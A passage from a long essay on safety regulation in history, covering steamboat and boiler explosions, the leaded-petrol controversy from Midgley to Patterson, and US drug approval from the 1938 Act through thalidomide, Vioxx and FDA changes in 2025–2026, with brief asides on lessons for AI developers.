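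The explosion rate halved between the second and third rows of the table. The analysis attributes that fall to the general trend, but a few dozen yearly figures are too few to rule out some effect from the 1838 law. It is also uncertain how much credit the 1852 law deserves, because the doctor pump, better water gauges and stronger boiler ends all spread at around the same time. Langlois and colleagues tested 1848 and 1850 as false start dates for the law and found no effect, which favours the law as the explanation. But Bernhardt reports that David Denault's earlier dissertation, the source of their data, gave the inspection service less credit.

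Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't include a measure of research, and much of the improvement came before the Franklin Institute had published anything. Mechanics and boatbuilders probably made the early gains through a series of small improvements. Much of what they learned came from accidents that killed passengers and crews.

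Burke was wrong if he meant that the market did nothing for safety, but a falling accident rate does not show that owners were doing enough. If the 1852 law caused even part of the later drop, many owners had not been taking useful precautions that were available to them. Western owners themselves supported licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have shifted the cost of training and selecting engineers away from owners, or that it may have stopped rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified men. The second reason would be a clear case of competitors wanting a common rule, meaning a limit that binds all of them.

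### The *Sultana*, insurance and the boiler code

The worst explosion happened while the stronger law was in force. On 27 April 1865, the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was licensed to carry 376 people but had more than 2,000 on board, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,100 to 1,800. The government was paying for each soldier carried, and by most accounts the captain had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler because he might have lost the soldiers to another boat during a proper repair. Congress passed further steamboat safety laws in 1866 and 1871.

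By then engineers were trying another approach, mainly for boilers on land. In Britain, associations of boiler owners had begun paying for regular inspections in the 1850s, and Marten's *On Steam Boiler Explosions* (1866) presented inspection to fellow engineers as a means of prevention. The same year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It inspected each boiler before insuring it and regularly afterward, and could refuse or withdraw cover if the owner did not fix a fault.

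Hartford's inspections changed the effect of insurance that had worried the Senate committee in 1840. Insurance without inspection reduces what an owner loses by being careless. Hartford had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so it had a reason to find faults first. Some people now propose a similar arrangement for AI developers. Hartford's inspectors also saw far more boilers than any one owner did, and could learn which designs and defects caused trouble.

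But owners did not have to buy insurance, and manufacturers could still sell cheap, badly made boilers. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for boiler construction two years later. Manufacturers then faced possible differences in the rules from state to state, and in 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee to write a standard set. Its first boiler code, the 1914 edition, specified materials, wall thickness, joints and safety valves. States and cities gradually wrote the code into law, and in those places a manufacturer could no longer undercut its rivals by using thinner iron.

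## Leaded petrol

Lead from car exhaust builds up in the body over years, and its effects are easy to blame on something else, whereas a bursting boiler kills people at once and nobody doubts the cause. Unlike steamboat owners, the companies that sold leaded petrol held a patent, so they could expect to profit from research on their product. They paid for research and controlled most of it for about forty years.

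### Engine knock and the choice of lead

A petrol engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Squeezing it harder gets more work out of each gallon. But if the pressure is too high for the fuel, part of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it, and the driver hears a knock. Knocking wastes fuel and can damage the engine, so it limited how efficient an engine car makers could build.

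Charles Kettering ran the research laboratories at General Motors, where Thomas Midgley led the search for a cure for engine knock. Midgley's team tried iodine, aniline and compounds of selenium and tellurium before finding in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead, a liquid, worked far better. About three cubic centimetres, less than a teaspoon, treated a gallon of petrol. Kettering admitted more than three years later that he still did not know definitely what happened inside a knocking engine, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). He also explained that the lead had at first fouled the spark plugs, so his team added a bromine compound that carried the lead out with the exhaust.

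*Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that petrol containing 10–20% ethyl alcohol prevented knock as well as leaded petrol did, and that about two dozen other countries used alcohol in motor fuel. Midgley knew this and called alcohol the fuel of the future in a 1922 internal memo. But any distiller could make alcohol, so competition would have kept profits low. Alcohol would also have replaced at least a tenth of the petrol in each gallon of fuel that an oil company sold.

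General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead in fuel and earn money on every treated gallon, whoever refined it. The additive cost about a cent per gallon. In March 1923 Midgley estimated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. DuPont, a chemical company that owned a large share of General Motors, made much of it.

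Lead also had a practical advantage, because refiners needed so little of it. Some alternatives were dangerous too. In Baltimore, 70% of the petrol sold in 1923 contained benzol, a poisonous product of coal now called benzene. At the 1925 conference, a Standard Oil representative asked whether benzol had harmed anyone in Baltimore, and a city health official replied that his department had not investigated.

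### What people knew when sales began

Lead had been poisoning workers since antiquity. Alice Hamilton, a leading American expert on industrial disease, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois. But nobody had measured how breathing small amounts of lead from exhaust for years would affect the general public.

Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe how officials missed an early chance to investigate the risks of leaded petrol. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that the experiments might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data.

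In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the company had thought seriously about it but had no experimental data. He was nevertheless confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Sales began on 1 February 1923.

The official who preferred to wait for results from ordinary use was recommending what Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by doing. But people learn little about a slow poison by using it unless somebody measures its effects, and nobody had arranged to do that.

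### The deaths of 1924

The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and suffer violent tremors. Rosner and Markowitz report that of 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead unit, five died and 35 became seriously ill. Others had already died at a General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey. A speaker at the 1925 conference put the total at 11 deaths, while Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, puts it at 17 or more.

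The companies were ignorant of some of the danger, but they had also received clear warnings. Midgley told the conference that his staff had watched for the usual signs of lead poisoning, but that with tetraethyl lead these appeared only after a worker was seriously ill. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway a month before the disaster found its precautions "grossly inadequate". At a press conference Midgley washed his hands in the additive to show that it was harmless, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

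New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. But the deaths did not prove that exhaust was dangerous, because the workers had absorbed the concentrated additive and drivers used it heavily diluted. The US Bureau of Mines had been testing exhaust on animals, and it published reassuring preliminary results the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. It concluded that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote".

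General Motors paid for this study under a contract that at first left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them, which the bureau granted. Hamilton and other scientists also criticized the experiment because good ventilation had kept lead dust from accumulating around the animals.

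### The 1925 conference and the expert committee

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May, Cumming brought together more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and trade unions in Washington. He told them that no federal law let his service stop the sale of such a product, even if it proved harmful. He had also lacked the money for an investigation, so the Bureau of Mines had done it.

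Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread about 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted proof before sales resumed that it would not. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated that a person might inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours on a busy street. By one published estimate, a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning eventually.

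Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the country's oil last longer. He argued that only proof of harm should stop its use. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who had been studying workers at the Dayton plant, promised that the company would withdraw leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public.

The proof that Kehoe's offer required would have been hard to get. David Edsall of Harvard told the conference that the only way to measure the danger was to study large numbers of people living where leaded petrol was in general use. If he was right, critics could not show how much harm the product did until the public had been breathing its exhaust for years.

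Cumming then appointed seven experts, including Edsall, and asked them to report by the new year if possible. They examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. The study compared drivers, garage workers and filling-station attendants who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with men from two factories known to have serious lead dust. Some of the men had used leaded petrol for about two years.

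Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the states regulated the product. They added that their study was small and short, and that wider or longer use might cause chronic disease. They wanted the investigation to continue under the Surgeon General and urged that Congress fund it.

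The conclusion was defensible on the evidence the committee had, as long as the follow-up took place, but Rosner and Markowitz found that it never did. Ethyl and scientists working for it carried out the later studies, and leaded petrol went back on sale. According to Kovarik, about 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

### Robert Kehoe and research paid for by the seller

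Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, became the central figure in this research. He was also a professor at the University of Cincinnati and headed a laboratory named after Kettering. In 1928 he wrote that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry rather than the public could pay for further studies, with the Public Health Service supervising.

According to Kovarik, Kehoe held that people naturally absorb lead, that their bodies can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. Kehoe put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which a doctor could detect symptoms.

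Part of the reasoning went back to a dispute at the 1925 conference. Kehoe had tested men in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had sold leaded petrol, and found lead in all the samples analysed so far. Aub and Edsall replied that healthy people normally excreted none, and Edsall suspected a laboratory error. Later measurements confirmed that ordinary Americans did carry lead, so Kehoe was closer to the truth on this point. But that did not make the lead natural. If everyone had already absorbed it from paint, pipes and food, comparing one group with another could not show what a person without lead would be like.

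Kehoe's standard of proof required critics to demonstrate illness in the public, but they had very little money to do so. Companies with an interest in the answer paid for most of the research. A Public Health Service official later called it extremely unusual for one small group to do all the work on a medical subject. Independent researchers also met resistance. In 1943, Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with lead poisoning. The lead industry offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it.

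All of this could have happened even if Kehoe was honest. He told the 1925 conference that his data were inadequate and needed further work. But a laboratory that depends on a seller has little reason to look for harm that nobody is asking about, such as effects on children too mild for a doctor to notice.

### Clair Patterson and the natural level of lead

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who wanted to calculate the age of the Earth. Uranium slowly decays into lead, so he needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had developed strict methods to keep it out, he realized that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level.

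In a 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He called Kehoe's threshold an opinion without evidence. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and thought it badly wrong, but advised the journal to print it so that other scientists could refute it. They gave opposing testimony to a Senate committee in 1966.

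Patterson lost research funding, and oil industry members of his university's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. His later work on polar ice and deep-sea sediments supported his conclusion. Ice from before the industrial revolution contained much less lead than recent ice and gave scientists an uncontaminated comparison that they could not get by testing living people.

This showed that people's exposure to lead was unnatural, but not how it affected them. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of about 2,500 schoolchildren. Teeth keep a record of exposure from earlier years, while blood tests show mainly recent exposure. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for differences in family background.

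### Catalytic converters and the phase-out

Health research was only one reason for the end of leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three other pollutants by 90%. General Motors chose to do this with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean the exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum, so General Motors now needed unleaded petrol. It had introduced leaded petrol but had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

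Cars with converters went on sale in the mid-1970s. The Environmental Protection Agency had also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest of their petrol, and Ethyl sued. An appeals court panel ruled for Ethyl in 1974, but the full court reversed the decision in 1976. It held that the agency could act as a precaution, without first proving actual harm. Howard had proposed nearly the opposite rule in 1925.

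American petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. The United States limited it to 0.1 grams in 1986 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Average blood lead in young children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by the mid-1990s. The removal of lead from petrol was probably the main reason, although manufacturers were also removing it from paint and food cans. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, and some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

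In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that lead-related heart disease had been killing as many as 5,000 Americans a year (Type Investigations, 2000). The agency first used a national health survey to relate men's blood lead to their blood pressure. It then used long-term studies of heart disease to estimate how many deaths the higher blood pressure would cause. The first step is less certain, because other factors, such as heavy drinking, could raise both blood lead and blood pressure. But the calculation covered only middle-aged men, so it left out women, older people and the damage to children's brains.

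### How much haste mattered

The companies were in a hurry at the start. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told a senior colleague to treat production "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. Nobody else could sell tetraethyl lead, but other oil companies were introducing knock-resistant petrol made by new refining methods, which *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* gives as the reason for Kettering's hurry. The rush to build plants may well have contributed to the workers' deaths, and that part of the case fits the claim about competition.

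Competition explains the decades of public exposure much less well. Ethyl kept its product off the market for more than nine months and still came to dominate the market. The follow-up study the committee wanted would not have delayed sales, because it required leaded petrol to be in use. The companies had the time and money to learn more, but they would have lost a very profitable product if the research had found serious harm.

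Rivals supplied some of the criticism. The owner of a competing car company accused the Bureau of Mines of serving General Motors, and Ford recommended alcohol as a fuel to a member of the expert committee. More competition from lead-free fuels might have given more companies a reason to publicize the danger. Standard Oil sold benzol blends, but it had little reason to publicize the danger because it also owned part of Ethyl.

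Henderson wanted sellers to prove such products harmless before putting them into general use, as United States law later required of medicines. That would have put the burden of proof on Ethyl, but a short study of 252 men could have satisfied the regulator. Someone other than the seller would still have needed to keep looking for slower effects afterwards.

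## Medicines before and after proof of safety was required

Until 1938, an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* reports that Congress banned the sale of mislabelled drugs between states in 1906 and false claims of benefit in 1912, but neither law required any tests. The law began to require safety tests only after a mass poisoning. Medicines have since become the best-known example of pre-market approval, a rule that forbids sale until a regulator accepts evidence of safety or of benefit.

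### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs to cure bacterial infections. Nobody held a patent on the basic compound, and *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes how the drug's success led companies to sell their own versions. Doctors had safely given it as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid.

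Massengill's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Massengill began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide in early September. The solvent destroyed patients' kidneys. Akst reports in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* that 105 people died, 71 of them adults.

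A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage kidneys. Competition may explain why Massengill wanted a liquid version quickly, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the company skipped such cheap tests. Skipping them looks more like carelessness that the law allowed.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a medicine for being poisonous, but it could treat the product as mislabelled because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. FDA inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, and patients had drunk most of the rest. Akst estimates that the recall saved as many as 4,000 lives.

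The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The agency had 60 days to object and could extend that to 180. If it did not object, the company could start selling the drug. Such rules depend on enforcement. In 2022 more than 300 children died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in poisonings linked to cough syrups that contained diethylene glycol and a related chemical, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

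### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. It had found no dose that killed laboratory rodents, and it advertised the drug as completely safe. Companies later sold thalidomide in more than 40 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. Grünenthal had not tested whether the drug could harm a fetus, although some other companies were already testing new medicines on pregnant animals.

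By 1960 doctors were reporting that long use of thalidomide could damage the nerves. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked the drug to a wave of children born with missing or shortened limbs, and its manufacturer, Grünenthal, withdrew it later that month. It had harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy.

The American company William S. Merrell had applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She had worked on the elixir investigation as a student. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* credits her with identifying the poison, although Ballentine credits a laboratory of the American Medical Association.

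Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence consisted largely of testimonials from doctors. Each time she told the company its application was incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. In February 1961 she read a letter about nerve damage in a British medical journal. She then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus. The company contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval and gave up in March 1962.

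Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she did not need to, because the 1938 Act required Merrell to show that the drug was safe. If she had needed to prove harm, as Robert Kehoe had demanded of critics of leaded petrol, the drug would probably have gone on sale before anyone could prove it.

But the Act left a large gap by letting companies hand out unapproved drugs for research. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors this way. The 1962 amendments tightened the rules on such research and required doctors to get patients' consent, with some exceptions. They also ended the rule that let companies sell a drug if the FDA missed its deadline.

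The amendments are best known for requiring evidence that a drug works. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and useless medicines for years, and the thalidomide scandal gave his stalled bill enough support to pass.

The FDA then had to check whether the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and judged 1,051 ineffective. Companies had competed for up to 24 years under a rule that required proof only of safety, and their customers had not driven these products off the market. Patients and doctors often cannot tell whether a medicine helped, because many people recover without one.

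### What each stage of testing reveals

A company now takes a new drug through these steps:

1. *Laboratory and animal tests.* Scientists study how the drug acts on cells and look for poisonous effects in animals. This gives some understanding of mechanism and an early warning of harm.
2. *Phase 1.* Between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take increasing doses. Researchers learn how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and which doses cause immediate harm.
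3. *Phase 2.* Up to several hundred patients take it. Researchers look for signs of benefit and choose a dose.
4. *Phase 3.* Usually 300 to 3,000 patients take part. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and learn how often it works and what the common side effects are. This is mainly understanding of behaviour.
5. *Review.* FDA staff check the company's data and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
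6. *Use after approval.* Doctors' reports, medical records and further trials can reveal harm that is rare, slow or confined to people whom the trials left out.

FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that researchers need the comparison in phase 3 to separate a drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. They usually assign patients to the groups at random, so that the groups are alike apart from the treatment. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

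Animal tests are a weaker guide. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted them hastily after the elixir deaths and that animals predict harm in humans poorly. Thalidomide offers some support for the second claim, since rats and mice are fairly resistant to the damage it does to a human fetus. But rabbits are not, and almost any animal test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous.

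None of these steps requires a company to know why its drug works. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) reported that up to 18% of approved drugs lacked a well-defined mechanism. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy. Scientists did not identify the main protein it binds to until 2010.

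A convincing mechanism can also mislead doctors. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. A large trial of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, tested whether this saved lives. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as expected but could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

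### How approval changes the race

Drug companies still race each other to market, but they can no longer get ahead by skipping the required trials. To win the race, a company has to be the first to produce evidence that the regulator accepts. This supports the view of Askell and colleagues that regulation helps explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. Some people want a similar approval step for AI models.

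Evidence is expensive, and only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market. The law rewards successful companies with a period in which rivals cannot sell copies, a reward steamboat owners could not expect for research on boilers. Patents provide some of this protection. For at least the first four or five years after the FDA approves a new chemical drug, a rival also cannot apply to sell a copy by relying on the first company's trials. For drugs made from living cells, the FDA cannot approve such a copy for 12 years.

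Lawmakers have also used exclusivity to encourage companies to gather particular kinds of evidence. Since 1997, companies that test a drug in children at the FDA's request have been able to get another six months without competition. They get the extra time even if the drug turns out not to help children, so they have less reason to avoid tests that might show this.

Patients and insurers pay for these trials through higher prices. Doctors had used colchicine for gout for generations, but nobody had run the trials that modern approval requires. In 2009 one company won three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks after running them, including a week-long trial in 184 patients. The price rose from about 9 cents a pill to nearly $5. The trial showed that a lower dose worked as well as the traditional one with fewer side effects, but a public grant could have paid for it at far less cost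 to patients.

### Patents and the length of trials

A patent lasts 20 years from the date of application, and companies usually apply before they begin testing in people. Suppose a company begins trials two years after applying, and the FDA's review takes one year. If the trials last four years, 13 years of the patent remain when sales begin, but if they last 12 years, only 5 remain.

American law makes up for some of the lost time by extending protection by half of the trial period and all of the review period, up to a total of five years, but not beyond 14 years after approval. In the example, this leaves 14 years of protection after the short trials and 10 after the long ones. The company with the longer trials also waits eight more years for its first sale.

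Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for the effects of this in cancer research, where showing that a drug prolongs life takes longer if patients already live a long time. They matched survival records for different cancers and stages with a register of trials from 1973 to 2011. There were about 9% fewer trials where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. The register held roughly 17,000 trials for cancers that had come back, but only about 500 for preventing cancer.

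Scientific difficulty could explain some of this pattern, so the study also made two other comparisons. Publicly funded trials focused less on patients with short expected survival than privately funded trials did. In blood cancers, regulators had long accepted changes in blood cells or bone marrow as evidence of benefit, so companies could finish trials without waiting to see how long patients lived. The link between longer survival and less research was largely absent in those cancers.

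Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. This figure is much less certain than the pattern in the trials, because it assumes that the missing research would have been about as productive as the research that was done. They could not fully separate the effect of patents from the effect of companies' and investors' general impatience. Either way, requiring evidence made some companies avoid the questions that take longest to answer.

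Starting a drug's patent term when sales begin would remove much of the penalty for long trials. Another remedy is to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as tumour size, that researchers use to predict whether patients will benefit. Relying on them too readily is risky. In the trial of encainide and flecainide, both drugs improved the surrogate measurement but killed patients.

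### Review deadlines and safety

By the 1980s the FDA was taking more than two years to review a typical new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. These are now about ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one, usually counted from the end of an initial two-month check. The FDA can miss a deadline, but KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that Congress considered the agency's record on deadlines when renewing the fees, which by 2008 covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs.

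Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether the deadlines had led to worse decisions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they compared the approval times of drugs reviewed from 1950 to 2004 with later withdrawals, the discontinuation of particular forms of a drug, and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind a label can carry.

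After 1992, approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Of the 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004, 97 were approved in the two months before their deadline. KFF Health News reports that 14% of these later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. Those percentages represent only about 14 and 7 drugs, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The FDA disputed the findings and said it would not approve a drug before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them, CTV News reported. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. This may be because difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, but the paper also found signs that deadlines had cut short the final discussions.

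Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared all the drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black box warnings. Both results could be right, since deadlines may have led to mistakes with some drugs while the extra reviewers prevented mistakes with others.

Faster reviews also helped patients. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew cut that gain by at most about 56,000 years. By these estimates, the deadlines and fees were worth having, even if some decisions were rushed. The FDA has no competitors, so the haste came from pressure by companies, patients and Congress.

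### The cost of waiting for evidence

The best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to estimate that the number would hardly have fallen without the law. He concluded that the lost innovation far outweighed the money patients saved on useless drugs, and that the overall effect was like a 5–10% tax on medicines.

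But the fall had begun before 1962, and other countries also had fewer new drugs in the 1960s. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which was slower to demand proof of benefit. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the amendments caused a large part of the American decline, but not all of it. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, judging by how many older products later failed the FDA's checks.

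Delay also matters. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Americans went without practolol, for example, a heart drug used in Britain that appeared to reduce deaths after heart attacks, but they also avoided its side effects. The drug damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

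The FDA also has an incentive to be too cautious. Newspapers report on identifiable victims when it approves a harmful drug, but hardly anyone can tell which patients would have lived if it hadn't delayed a useful one.

AIDS was an exception, because patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and organized protests to get them sooner. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, based largely on a single trial of 282 patients. A drug's benefit can be proven quickly when it is this large, since nineteen patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT.

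In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit later. Confirmation can be slow, because companies are in less of a hurry to finish a trial when they can already sell the drug. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

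### Vioxx and the limits of trials

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, about five months after its closest competitor, Celebrex. CTV News lists it among the drugs approved just before their deadline. More than 5,000 people had taken part in its trials, most of them for less than six months. Its maker, Merck, spent about $160 million advertising it to Americans in 2000 alone, and about 20 million of them eventually took it.

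Merck had designed Vioxx to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial of 8,076 patients, published in 2000, those taking Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks than those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must have been protecting the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA negotiated with Merck for more than a year before a warning appeared on the label in April 2002. Until 2007, the FDA had no power to order label changes or new safety trials after a drug was approved.

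The clearest evidence came from a trial in which Merck tested a new use for Vioxx, preventing growths in the colon. In the trial, 2,586 people took either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Short trials could easily have missed this. At those rates, in a three-month trial with 2,500 people in each group, there would be on average about nine such events on Vioxx and five on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors were also unlikely to notice the problem, because heart attacks are common in older people. Lenz could link thalidomide to the children's injuries partly because such injuries were otherwise rare.

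But the risk could have been identified before 2004. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined the trial results in the order the trials finished and found that, by the end of 2000, the data already showed about twice as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on placebo or other painkillers. The approval process had forced Merck to collect evidence before selling the drug. After approval, Merck had less reason to look for harm, and competition with Celebrex gave it a strong reason to sell to as many people as possible.

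### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for drugs that served national priorities, promising companies a decision within one to two months. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference.

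By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* (2026), it had also reportedly stopped moving new applications forward, though the agency said the programme was continuing. It is too early to know whether the drugs with vouchers will have more safety problems than others. The FDA had also lost about 20% of its workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton* (2026).

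The evidence companies need is also changing. For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials, although a 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that treats this as a routine option. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no clear reduction in the standard of proof. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA might now have to justify asking for a second trial, which would move part of the burden of proof from the company to the regulator.

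Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial and a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, that half of them work, and that each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Requiring one trial would let through 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones. Requiring two would block almost all of those useless drugs, but it would also block 45 of the working ones and take more time and money. Supporting evidence could make it safer to rely on a single trial, but only if it is good enough to identify some of the useless drugs.

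For some very rare diseases, even one ordinary trial is impossible. In 2025 doctors treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. The FDA then proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments like this. BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* (2026) lists its requirements, including a well-understood biological fault, a treatment that acts on that fault or its effects, and good records of what happens to untreated patients. Researchers would still have to show that patients improved.

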